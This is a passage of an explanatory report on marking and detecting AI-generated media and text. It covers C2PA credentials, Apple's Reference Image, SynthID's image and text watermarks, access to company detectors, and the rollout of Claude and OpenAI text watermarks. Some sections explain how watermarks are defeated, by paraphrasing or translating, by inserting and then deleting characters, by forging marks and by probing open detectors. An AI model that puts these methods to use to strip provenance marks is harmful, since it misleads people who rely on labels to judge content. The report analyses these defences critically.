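| Microsoft Designer | Yes, in February 2026 | Young and colleagues |
| Meta AI | Apparently not, in March 2026 | Indicator |
| Leica M11-P, Nikon Z6 III, Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II cameras | Yes, the cameras support it | Young and colleagues |

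### Membership without credentials

Meta is the clearest case of a company helping to run the standard without using it on its own AI output. Eighteen months after Meta joined the steering committee, Indicator found that images and videos from meta.ai did not seem to have Content Credentials. C2PA does not require its members to use the standard.

Meta did mark images in another way, with the ordinary, unsigned photo metadata that IPTC identified. A cooperative platform can recognize an image from this metadata, but anyone with a metadata editor can delete the entry or add it to a real photograph. Meta could fairly say it marked these images, but it would struggle to call the mark "robust", the word it accepted at the White House.

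The credentials that companies attach aren't always compatible. OpenAI and Google use different versions of the C2PA specification. In the March 2026 audit, Pinterest recognized OpenAI's simpler manifests but missed Google's more complex ones. IPTC recommends that every generator record the AI origin in both the signed manifest and the ordinary metadata, to give platforms the best chance of finding it.

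Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms had the talent to implement C2PA immediately and "simply need the will to prioritize it". The mismatch at Pinterest suggests that a lack of will is only part of the problem. Pinterest had built a working reader, but it could still fail when a generator changed how it wrote its manifests. The conformance program is meant to catch such incompatibilities, but it had begun only the year before.

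### Apple builds its own system

Apple, which signed the White House commitments in July 2024, has taken a separate approach to both AI-altered and genuine photographs. It chose Google's SynthID watermark for photographs altered with Apple's AI tools, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). In September 2026, it introduced Reference Image, a system for genuine photographs, on the iPhone 18 Pro.

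Most C2PA cameras sign a picture after software has processed it. In Apple's Reference Image mode, the camera sensor signs the raw data before the phone's operating system receives it. This creates a secure digital negative, with signed time stamps showing the earliest and latest times the photographer could have taken the picture. If the photographer chooses, Apple's servers check the negative, turn it into a viewable picture and sign that picture. Photographers have to switch the mode on, and it works only with the main camera.

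Apple (2026) objects to C2PA on the grounds that an attacker can compromise any point in the editing chain without viewers being able to tell, and that credentials can endanger photographers by linking a picture to a person or device. The first objection is largely consistent with Microsoft's findings. Young and colleagues concluded that an ordinary offline camera can't provide high-confidence credentials, and recommended secure hardware inside the device. But they regard this as an improvement to make within C2PA rather than a reason to leave it.

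Someone could photograph an AI picture on a screen, and Apple's sensor would give the photo a valid signature. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection online and also criticized the system's dependence on Apple's servers for anonymity. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Gregory, who works at the human rights organization WITNESS and helped develop C2PA's guidance on harms, notes that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether its fraud checks cover pictures of screens. He still considers Apple's system the most reliable method of capture so far.

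Reference Image also does not identify AI content. It can support a claim that a photograph is real, but a missing Apple signature is as uninformative as missing Content Credentials. Marking AI output therefore still depends on SynthID and C2PA, and platforms that want to verify photographs have another system to support.

### Privacy and display

The privacy objection is older than Apple's system. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. For example, a journalist's picture could expose its source if the credential recorded the location and the device used.

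C2PA replies that the core standard doesn't require anyone's identity, that naming a person requires an optional extension, and that editing software can remove sensitive statements. In one of its examples, a human rights worker films police violence and sends the footage to an organization, which removes the worker's details to protect their identity. Microsoft has also released a prototype that lets people verify a file without learning who signed it.

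C2PA's privacy protections depend on the companies that build the products. The World Privacy Forum warns that an implementation could override the standard's privacy guidance, and a photographer may not know which details a camera has recorded. AI-generated pictures carry less risk because the signature usually identifies a large company with millions of users, so a rule that suits AI generators could still put photographers at risk.

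The remaining complaint is that the public rarely sees the information. Young and colleagues posted a picture from Microsoft Designer to several platforms in February 2026. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, displayed the Content Credentials symbol automatically. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared after the uploader requested one, and its position and detail varied by platform. The team wants C2PA to develop display standards based on research into what viewers understand.

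Andrew Jenks, C2PA's executive chair and one of the study's coauthors, had already responded to The Washington Post's findings in October 2025. He said that users must have access to information about how content was made, and that the industry had to keep "evolving our approaches" to make that possible. C2PA released version 1.0 of its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) the following July, more than five years after its founding.

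## Invisible watermarks and the public tools that read them

An invisible watermark can survive much of the everyday handling that strips Content Credentials. But while software can verify a cryptographic signature exactly, it can only estimate whether a compressed picture contains a watermark's faint pattern. The company that runs the detector decides who may use it and how many errors to accept.

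### How software hides a mark and finds it again

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind marks pictures with a pair of neural networks. An encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly changed pixels. A decoder gives any picture a score, which is high if the picture seems to contain the mark.

Engineers train the two networks together. The encoder marks a picture, and the training program distorts marked and unmarked pictures in ordinary ways, such as cropping or compressing them. The decoder classifies each picture as marked or unmarked, and the program adjusts both networks slightly based on the decoder's mistakes. Over many rounds, the encoder learns to produce patterns that survive distortion, and the decoder gets better at recognizing them.

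The engineers also limit how much the encoder can visibly change the picture, since it could otherwise cover the picture with an obvious pattern. They require that d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε, where x is the original picture, f(x) is the marked copy, d measures the visible difference between them, and ε is the largest difference they will accept. A larger ε allows a stronger mark, but more people will notice it.

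SynthID adds its mark after an image is generated. Some other watermarks are added during generation, which can avoid any loss of quality but ties the mark to one generator. Google wanted a single mark for all its current and future image models. Adding the mark afterward also made it easier to offer SynthID to other companies, whose generators Google doesn't control.

For audio, SynthID hides the signal in the waveform. For video, it marks the frames and the soundtrack separately, as Rijo explains. A detector can therefore find a mark in ten seconds of the soundtrack and none in the frames, which would be useful if someone had laid an AI voice over genuine footage.

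A watermark can also carry a short message, called a payload, that identifies the model or company behind a file. The version of SynthID for outside partners fits 136 bits into a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. Recovering the whole payload is harder than detecting the watermark. In Google's tests, the decoder read 99.59% of the bits correctly after random everyday changes to the pictures. If errors were independent, it would recover all 136 bits in only about 57% of pictures (0.9959^136 ≈ 0.57). The real share is likely higher because errors probably cluster in the most damaged pictures, and error-correction bits would raise it further.

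SynthID scores whether a mark is present separately from reading its payload, the data the mark carries, so a damaged picture can register as marked even when nobody can tell which model made it. Under the White House commitment, marks were supposed to identify the service or model, which is harder than detecting that a mark is present.

### Choosing the threshold

A decoder's score becomes a yes or no only when someone picks a threshold. A simplified watermark shows what is at stake. Suppose the mark is a fixed pattern of 100 bits, and the detector counts how many bits in a file match it. In an unmarked file, each bit matches by chance half the time, so the average is 50 matches. The probability of getting at least 75 is

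P(X ≥ 75) = [C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] / 2^100 ≈ 0.00000028

where C(100,k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. A detector that requires 75 matches would therefore raise about 3 false alarms per 10 million unmarked files, or roughly 280 per billion.

Requiring more matches reduces false alarms but means that more damaged files are missed. The table below uses a hypothetical marked file that editing has damaged so that the decoder reads each bit correctly only 80% of the time.

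| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked files | Damaged marked files detected |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | about 39,000 | 99% |
| 75 | about 280 | 91% |
| 80 | fewer than 1 | 56% |

The right threshold depends on how people use the detector. Google's researchers compared watermarks at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. Suppose a platform scans a million files at that rate, and 100 of them carry the mark. The detector would find nearly all 100 but also flag about 1,000 unmarked files, so ten out of eleven positive results would be wrong. Positive results from the same detector are much more reliable when a journalist checks pictures that already look suspicious. If half of those pictures carry the mark, only about one positive result in a thousand is wrong.

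The coin-flip calculation oversimplifies real watermarks. Gowal and colleagues point out that the individual bits usually don't behave like fair coins. If a plain white background pushed many bits in the same direction, for example, false alarms could be far more common on such pictures than the formula predicts.

They recommend measuring how often unmarked pictures score high instead of assuming a rate. The detector compares a new picture's score with the scores of n pictures known to be unmarked. If m of them score at least as high, the estimated probability that an unmarked picture would score so high is (m + 1)/(n + 1). If all of 9,999 unmarked pictures score lower, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. An estimate as low as 3 in 10 million would require more than three million unmarked pictures. The same method can use marked pictures to estimate the probability that a marked picture would score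 so low, and a detector can return no result when the evidence is weak both for and against a watermark.

### What a robust mark costs

Robustness, picture quality and payload length trade off against one another. Google judged quality mainly by asking people. During development, team members compared marked and unmarked versions side by side and tried to spot the marked one. The goal was a success rate near 50%, the same as guessing. For the published comparison, outside raters looked for flaws in 1,000 AI-generated pictures and gave 10,000 ratings for each watermarking method, half of them for marked versions.

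The partner version of SynthID caused the fewest visible flaws. StegaStamp, an older research watermark, caused the most, but its decoder found every mark even after the strongest noise and compression in the test. It found only about 15% after the strongest spatial changes, a category that includes cropping and rotation.

To test robustness, the researchers applied 30 common changes to 10,000 photographs. With each change at its most severe, they detected 99.72% of SynthID marks, against 83.37% for the next best method. On the hardest category, combinations of several changes, the figures were 98.06% and 55.96%. These are very good results for ordinary handling, but they come from the company that makes the watermark, and the researchers tested the version for partners, not the one in Google's own products.

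Flat logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs are difficult to mark invisibly because they have little room to hide a watermark, and the researchers say they can choose to leave nearly uniform images unmarked. A negative result on a simple logo is therefore even less informative than one on a photograph.

The robustness figures also don't measure resistance to deliberate attack. People can weaken or remove invisible watermarks, and they can try to forge one on a genuine picture to discredit the picture. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive. Google can keep improving its decoder, but it can't change the marks in files already in circulation, so any weakness in an old encoder remains in every file it marked.

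### From one company's trial to a shared watermark

Google's 2023 trial of SynthID began less than six weeks after the White House pledge and covered only images from one generator, Imagen. Gowal and Kohli (2023) acknowledged in *Identifying AI-generated images with SynthID* that the watermark wasn't "foolproof against extreme image manipulations".

Google then extended the mark across its own generators. It reported more than 10 billion marked items in May 2025, 20 billion that November, and 100 billion images and videos in May 2026, along with 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026 the total had passed 180 billion, according to *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026).

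The growth is real but hard to measure because the sources use different units. Google's posts give totals in "pieces of content" or in images and videos, while Gowal and colleagues report over ten billion "images and video frames". A ten-second clip at 24 frames per second could count as one item or as 240.

Other companies adopted SynthID slowly at first. Nvidia became a partner in early 2025 (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*) and began marking videos from a preview of its Cosmos models on its developer site. OpenAI had announced its own invisible watermark alongside DALL·E 3. Google's researchers noted in October 2025 that OpenAI had still not released it, although the company did use an audio watermark in its Voice Engine. In May 2026, almost three years after the White House pledge, OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images instead.

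On the same day, Google announced that the South Korean internet company Kakao and the voice company ElevenLabs were also "bringing SynthID technology to more of their AI-generated content". Weatherbed (2026) pointed out in *Google is trying to make deepfake detection more accessible for everyone* that Google didn't specify which models or content this would cover.

Apple followed in June, announcing that photos adjusted with its AI tools would automatically carry the mark (Apple, 2026). Its image generator, Image Playground, would add it to every picture, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026). The timing mattered because the new version was the first that could make photorealistic pictures.

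A mark that a detector can read is stronger evidence of deployment than a partnership announcement. The table shows which kind of evidence exists for each company that Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists for its public detector.

| Company | SynthID announced | Announced coverage | Readable with Google's public detector in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2023 | Images at first, later audio, video and text | Yes, except text |
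| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Video from Cosmos | Yes |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Images, then supported audio from July | Yes |
| Kakao | May 2026 | Not specified | Yes |
| ElevenLabs | May 2026 | Not specified | Not listed |
| Apple | June 2026 | AI-edited photos and Image Playground | "Soon" |

A "yes" means that Google's detector can recognize the company's mark, but not that every product the company sells adds one. ElevenLabs isn't on the list, so the public couldn't count on Google's detector to find SynthID in its recordings, which may or may not carry it.

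OpenAI's DALL·E 2 put a visible mark, a row of colored squares, on its pictures, but OpenAI told users that they were allowed to remove it. The logo on Sora videos was a more serious attempt to inform viewers. Viewers can see a logo without a detector or a platform's cooperation, but ordinary editing can crop it out or cover it. An invisible mark can survive such edits but needs a detector to read it, so a company that wants to reach both viewers and investigators has good reason to use both kinds.

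### The first detectors served selected users

Google met the 2023 promise of a checking tool almost immediately, but only for a very small group of cloud customers in a trial. They could scan a picture for the watermark and get one of three results: present, possibly present, or not present.

On 20 May 2025, Google announced the SynthID Detector, a separate website that highlighted the parts of a file most likely to contain the watermark. Early testers got access first, while journalists, media professionals and researchers could join a waiting list. In 2024, OpenAI had previewed a different kind of tool, a classifier that predicted from a picture's appearance whether OpenAI's generator had made it. Gowal and colleagues considered the classifier's early results rather fragile after certain changes to the picture.

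Ordinary users got their first SynthID check on 20 November 2025, when Google added one to its Gemini assistant (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). At first, it covered only images and detected only Google's own watermarks. Gemini combined the watermark check with "its own reasoning" to produce an answer. This may give users useful context, but a detected watermark is much stronger evidence than a chatbot's assessment of a picture, so users need to know which one an answer is based on.

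Gemini's verification tool was still suited to occasional use after Google added video and audio. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* tells users to sign in and upload one file at a time, with a limit of 100 MB per file and videos shorter than 90 seconds. Users should crop screenshots tightly around the picture, and collages won't give reliable results.

### Who should be able to check

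Google had a security reason for keeping its detector closed. An open detector lets attackers check whether their attempts to defeat a watermark have worked. Gowal and colleagues explain that a system used only inside one company is the easiest to defend. Marks become particularly easy to remove if outsiders get a copy of the decoder itself. They therefore consider limiting how often people can query a detector, or giving trusted customers the encoder without the decoder.

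An invisible watermark doesn't inform people who have no way to check for it, a problem Ball calls "Machine-Only Transparency". Outsiders also can't measure how often a closed detector fails, so the public has to rely on the company's own figures. And a waiting list for media professionals leaves out the people who most need to check, such as someone who has just received an alarming video from a relative.

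Security is a strong reason not to publish the decoder or allow unlimited queries, but a much weaker reason not to offer a website that allows each person a modest number of checks. Google seems to have reached this view. In October 2025 its researchers described verification as a service for trusted testers, and a month later anyone with the Gemini app could check an image.

Cryptographic signatures may eventually remove part of the conflict. Gowal and colleagues want future watermarks to include them, which would let anyone verify a mark without being able to create one. But a common type of signature takes 512 bits, nearly four times the payload of the version they tested, and a larger payload is harder to keep both invisible and robust.

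### OpenAI opens a tool while Google drops one

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI released a preview of a public website for checking whether an image came from ChatGPT, Codex or its API. The site checks for both Content Credentials and SynthID, and the result is inconclusive if it finds neither. In July the company extended the check to supported audio and gave developers API access, so a newsroom or platform can build the check into its own software.

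That day, Google extended its checks to Search and Chrome and reported that people had already used the check in Gemini 50 million times. It also offered businesses an API for detecting content from Google and other popular models, starting with selected partners. But Pushmeet Kohli, a vice president at Google DeepMind, told The Verge that the company had scrapped its separate SynthID website. Weatherbed observed that people would then have to use Google's AI products to find out whether a picture came from Google's AI, which might put off people who avoid those products.

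Each company's tool mostly detected content made with that company's own AI. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that Gemini could read only Google's SynthID marks, and OpenAI's site could read only OpenAI's. Gemini also began reading Content Credentials in May, so it could recognize a ChatGPT picture if the metadata was intact. If a screenshot had removed the metadata, the user had to guess which company's tool to try.

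### The August 2026 census

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organization WITNESS carried out the first comprehensive count and test of the detectors that AI companies offer. Laws in California and the EU had just begun to require such tools. The researchers chose 13 companies whose products had enough monthly traffic to meet California's threshold of one million users:

- Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI
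- Adobe, Midjourney, Mistral and Grok, the chatbot from xAI
- HeyGen and Synthesia, which make AI avatars
- ElevenLabs and Suno, which generate audio
- TikTok, as a platform with its own generative features

They left out Anthropic because it doesn't generate photorealistic images or videos. In all, they ran 243 tests.

Seven of the 13 companies did not appear to have a dedicated public detector. Among the rest, only one company's detector correctly identified all the images made by its own AI tool. Images from a company's own tool are the easiest to detect, since the company controls both the mark and the software that reads it. The White House signatories promised in 2023 that they would make their own tools' images detectable in this way.

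The result is less useful for ranking companies, because a detector that missed one image failed the test just as one that missed most of them did. A miss can also have several causes, such as a generator that didn't add a mark or a detector that didn't recognize one. Users get the same unhelpful answer either way, but the company would have to fix different things.

Only five of the 13 companies in the census signed the 2023 White House commitments: Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least two of the seven companies without a detector therefore never made the promise, so the census does not show that seven companies broke it. The findings are better evidence that, three years later, the most popular generators often came with no tool for checking a suspicious file.

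### Google opens its detector to everyone

Google reversed its decision on 7 October 2026, less than five months after Kohli said the website was gone. In *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, Kohli (2026) announced a standalone site that covers Google's marks and those of its partners. The new laws probably contributed, since they had taken effect two months earlier. The site was available worldwide in English, according to MediaPost's *Google's New-And-Improved Method For Verifying Synthetic Content* (2026).

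Someone with a screenshot could now check it for marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao at once, because the four companies used the same family of watermarks. This was more than the 2023 pledge had required.

*Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the site accepts 20 file formats. It returns either "Watermark detected" or "Watermark not detected", and for video and audio it shows which segments carry the mark. Google now describes a negative result more cautiously than in the original 2023 trial, when it meant that the picture was unlikely to have come from Imagen. Google now warns that a negative result doesn't entirely rule out AI, and acknowledges that the detector can, very rarely, find a mark in a file that never had one.

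Google tried to address the security objection by limiting use. Visitors must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative confirmed to Simons that there was no other way to get access. Visitors can check a limited number of files a day, and the terms forbid automated bulk checks. Google deletes each upload after returning the result but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours.

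These limits are reasonable for someone checking one suspicious video but poorly suited to researchers measuring how much AI content circulates before an election, who may need to check thousands of posts. The sign-in rule could also discourage a source who doesn't want a large technology company to link them to a sensitive file.

Google says people make about a million verification requests a day across its products. Its reported total of marked images and videos grew by about 80 billion between May and October, or more than 500 million a day. Even if every request concerned a newly marked file, people would be checking fewer than one in 500 new files. Gowal and colleagues expect automated checks, such as those run by social media services, to far outnumber requests from individuals.

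The public site also covers only images, video and audio, although Google had planned to include text in the 2025 version. On 2 December, *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reported that large technology companies were still having difficulty letting people check whether text came from their tools. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher, told Byrne that he was "gratified" to see the law pass but "disappointed" that the public still had no effective detectors.

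## Why watermarks for text took longer

The White House pledge of 2023 left out text, although methods for marking it already existed. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) traces the company's approach to a proposal Scott Aaronson made in 2022. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published another method, along with their code, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* in January 2023, six months before the pledge. Most companies that signed the pledge still waited to mark text until EU law required it.

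### Counting favored words

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token at random. The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues changes the scores just before the pick:

1. Software combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a random-looking number.
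2. It uses that number to sort the vocabulary into favored tokens and others.
3. It adds a small bonus to the score of each favored token.
4. It picks the next token as usual, and the pick is now more likely to be a favored one.

The sorting changes with each previous token, so readers don't see the same words cropping up again and again. Anyone with the key can repeat the sorting for a finished passage, without running the model, and count the favored tokens. A human writer doesn't know which tokens are favored and should use them only about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess:

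z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, g is the number of favored ones, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the key favors at each step. Unmarked text should contain about γT favored tokens. The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation around that number.

Suppose γ is 0.5 and each word is one token. If 130 of 200 words are favored, z = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. About 11 in a million human texts would score that high by chance. In a 50-word passage, the same 65% share gives z ≈ 2.1, which about 17,000 in a million human texts would reach. A detector strict enough to avoid false accusations would catch the long passage but miss the short one.

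In a test with a small model, Kirchenbauer and colleagues detected 98.4% of 200-token passages at a threshold of z = 4. Most of the misses were passages in which the model had little choice of words. After "Barack", for example, nearly every writer continues with "Obama", and a watermark that modestly favors other words won't change that. Favoring them strongly would change it but would also produce bad sentences.

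### How Google's method differs

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced SynthID-Text. The software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities, without adding a bonus to any of them, then uses a secret key to choose among them in a knockout tournament.

A one-round tournament shows why this can preserve quality. Suppose a model has written "The weather today was cold and", and "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely to come next. The software draws two candidates, which may be the same word. It uses the key and the preceding few tokens to assign each word a value of 0 or 1, then picks the candidate with the higher value, breaking ties at random. If "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" a 0, the software picks "overcast" whenever it draws that word at least once, which happens 75% of the time. In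 other contexts the values are reversed, so over many sentences each word still appears half the time.

The winning words have an average value of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for unmarked text, and the detector looks for that difference. If the model gave one word a 99% probability, the average would be only about 0.505. Code and factual answers are hard to watermark because their next word is often predictable. Google's researchers generally used 30 rounds, each with its own set of values, to collect more evidence from each token. They note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer words, so better models may be harder to watermark.

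Google tested the method on live users of its Gemini assistant to see whether they noticed a loss of quality. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Across nearly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up rates differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rates by 0.02%; neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment didn't measure how often a detector recognized the watermarked text.

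By October 2024, Google was watermarking Gemini's responses. It also released the method as open-source software. In a separate test on a small model, the method's 30 rounds slowed generation by 0.57%. Google had therefore shown that it could mark text with little loss of quality or speed almost two years before the EU's marking duty began to apply.

### The tool OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had a text watermark even earlier. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that it had been ready for about a year, after long internal debate. A person familiar with the project said, "It's just a matter of pressing a button", as quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*. If the report was right, OpenAI finished the tool around the time it signed the White House pledge.

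Slashdot's *OpenAI Grapples With Unreleased AI Detection Tool Amid Cheating Concerns* cites a newspaper report that the tool was 99.9% effective on substantial amounts of text. That figure doesn't separate missed AI texts from false accusations, which matter far more to a student.

In a survey OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, people worldwide supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one, according to the Journal's account in Willison (2024), *4th August 2024*. But nearly a third of loyal ChatGPT users said the technology would turn them off, as quoted by OODA Loop. Although some of those users might have stayed anyway, the result gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, since people can favor detection in general and not want it applied to their own writing.

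OpenAI responded by updating an earlier post, *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The update confirmed that the watermark existed and called it "highly accurate", even after localized changes such as paraphrasing. But people could defeat it by translating the text, having another AI model reword it, or asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. The last method works on watermarks that use the preceding tokens to decide which words to favor, because deleting the characters changes those tokens and the detector then checks for the wrong words.

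OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatize AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. People who had used ChatGPT, perhaps for legitimate help with their English, might be treated as cheats. Ordinary AI-text detectors cause a different problem. They look for a style typical of AI, rather than a watermark's key, and can mistake a non-native writer's own prose for a machine's.

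OpenAI pointed out that even a low false alarm rate would produce many false alarms across large volumes of text. The company said it had put pictures, video and sound first because people widely considered them riskier.

### Anthropic marks Claude's text

The first big public dispute over text watermarks came two years later. On 10 August 2026, eight days after the EU's marking duty took effect, Anthropic updated a help page to say it would mark text from new Claude models, PPC Land reported. Users can't turn the watermark off. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg took the low-key announcement as a sign that Anthropic saw the watermark as legal compliance rather than a new feature.

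Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text with its own key. The mark applies worldwide because the company doesn't yet have "a durable way to scope it by region", though it is still considering other approaches. It covers the Claude apps, the coding tool Claude Code, the API, and Claude models accessed through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

Anthropic had promised to add the watermark to older models too. By early December, its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text watermarks, including several released before August. For six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model picks words.

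Most readers can't check for the watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and for some companies that need it to meet their own legal duties. Anyone can check a file for Claude's Content Credentials, but this doesn't work for a pasted paragraph.

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to find the watermark without the key. He had Claude write a sentence ending in a forty-digit number and then choose one of four fruits. The watermark depends on the preceding tokens, so changing the last digit should shift the choice of fruit in a similar way however the sentence begins. On Claude Fable 5.1, a marked model, the share choosing the most common fruit varied by 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. On two models Anthropic had not yet marked, it varied by 7 and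 12 points.

The planned test was inconclusive because Fable refused 44% of the requests, and some digits more often than others. An unmarked model from another company also showed a shift about as large as Fable's. Better evidence came in November, after Anthropic added the watermark to one of the two comparison models, Sonnet 5. With the same prompts and no refusals, its figure rose from 12 points to 47. The other, Haiku 4.5, still showed little effect, although Anthropic now listed it as marked. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's result, but only Anthropic's detector can determine whether a particular response has one.

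### Complaints and replies

Many users objected, and TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* included a prediction that Claude would start "hemorrhaging customers". *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes business press reports of canceled subscriptions. Within a week, more than ten thousand people had endorsed a tool on the code-sharing site GitHub that was advertised as removing the mark, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

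Critics most often complained that steering a model's choice of words must make its writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva of the University of Sheffield, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU labeling code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, with the threshold set at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi and a European Commission spokesperson agreed, according to Uuk. All three had a stake in the rules they defended, so independent tests carry more weight.

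Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two freely downloadable models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. Across 500 questions, watermarked answers differed from unmarked ones no more than unmarked answers differed from each other. On 364 programming problems, Gemma did about equally well with and without the watermark, but Llama's success rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with it.

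The complaint about prose therefore looks mistaken for this method, and the complaint about code has some support. The same tests showed a larger problem for anyone relying on the mark, which is that the detector often missed it. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it recognized only 39% of marked passages at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400, and on code it did little better than guessing. The researchers used a simple detector, and a trained one might do better. Anthropic may also use different settings, which outsiders can't inspect.

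Some users feared that the watermark secretly identified them. Anthropic says it contains no information about the user, organization or chat. Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't confirm this, because a company could trace texts by giving each customer a different key. They want independent auditors to examine how companies manage their keys.

Proofreading also caused a dispute. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude's mark could flag human writing that the model had only corrected, which the law exempts. Anthropic replied the next day that a light proofread usually leaves too few of Claude's own words to detect. A translation does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. If someone writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it, a detector could therefore give the same result as for an essay Claude wrote.

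### What each company does now

OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. It covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, and API customers anywhere can turn it on, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). OpenAI is giving researchers access to the detector first.

OpenAI published test results with the announcement. Its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false alarm rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). These figures are much lower than the 99.9% reported in 2024, although that figure was for longer texts and possibly a different method.

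The table shows what the main developers were doing by early December 2026.

| Company | Text it marks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini responses, since 2024 | Google's public SynthID site doesn't cover text |
| Anthropic | Output from 19 listed Claude models, worldwide | Approved organizations |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex for eligible EU users; optional in the API | Researchers first |
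| Microsoft | Claude models sold through its Foundry service; no known watermark for its own assistant's text | Approved organizations, for Claude text |
| Meta | No known text watermark | No known detector |
| Mistral | No known text watermark | No known detector |

Meta and Microsoft have signed the EU labeling code, which commits them to marking AI content, but signing doesn't show that their products do it. Meta and Mistral also release models that people can download and run themselves. Dathathri and colleagues note that watermarking is hard to enforce on such models, since whoever runs one controls the software that picks the words.

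### Explaining the delay

Text watermarks are weak, which is a serious reason for caution. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, stress that no strong watermark can withstand someone who keeps adapting a text to remove it. Ordinary editing also does a lot of damage. In Google's experiments, SynthID-Text used the previous four tokens to set the values for the next one, so a token gives usable evidence only if it and the four before it are unchanged. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, only about 24% of the tokens still give usable evidence (0.75^5 ≈ 0.24). A watermark in a long passage can survive more editing because the passage starts with more evidence.

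Companies deployed text watermarks in 2026 even though the technique was still easy to defeat, so this weakness can't explain the timing. When OpenAI launched textGrain, it still described text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and its own tests supported that description. Anthropic adopted a method that Google had published two years earlier.

Commercial risk probably mattered more. OpenAI's survey gave it a specific reason to fear losing users, and the reaction to Claude's watermark suggests that the fear was reasonable, although no public figure shows how many customers left. In 2023, Andrew Ng had raised the risk that providers who watermark would lose users to rivals that don't. A legal duty on every provider reduces that risk. Anthropic made a similar point when it told its users that watermarking "won't be specific to Claude".

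Harm to honest users is a better argument for restricting detectors than for leaving text unmarked, because a mark can't be used to accuse anyone if nobody can read it. Anthropic and OpenAI both mark text and restrict access to their detectors, and OpenAI could have done so in 2023. Some risk remains, because schools can apply for access to Anthropic's detector, which can't distinguish an essay that Claude wrote from one that it heavily edited.

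The lack of any obligation best explains the timing. OpenAI had a working tool for about three years before it released a text watermark, two months after the EU's duty began. Both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the AI Act as their reason. OpenAI also limited automatic marking to the EU, which suggests it still didn't think the benefits outweighed the drawbacks where marking was optional.

Google is the exception. It watermarked Gemini's text in 2024, although no pledge or law in force required it to. It had developed the method itself and had evidence from millions of responses that users wouldn't notice the watermark. Google also gave the public no way to check text, so Gemini users had little reason to fear that a teacher or employer would find the watermark.

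## What social media platforms label in practice

By the autumn of 2026, most popular generators marked their pictures and videos. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 files with ten widely used AI tools that September and found machine-readable marks in 15 of them. Whether viewers learn anything from these marks depends on what each platform checks and where it puts the label.

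### How a platform decides to show a label

A platform knows when someone uses its built-in AI tools. For other content, it has four possible sources of evidence: the uploader's declaration, metadata such as Content Credentials, an invisible watermark, and its classifier.

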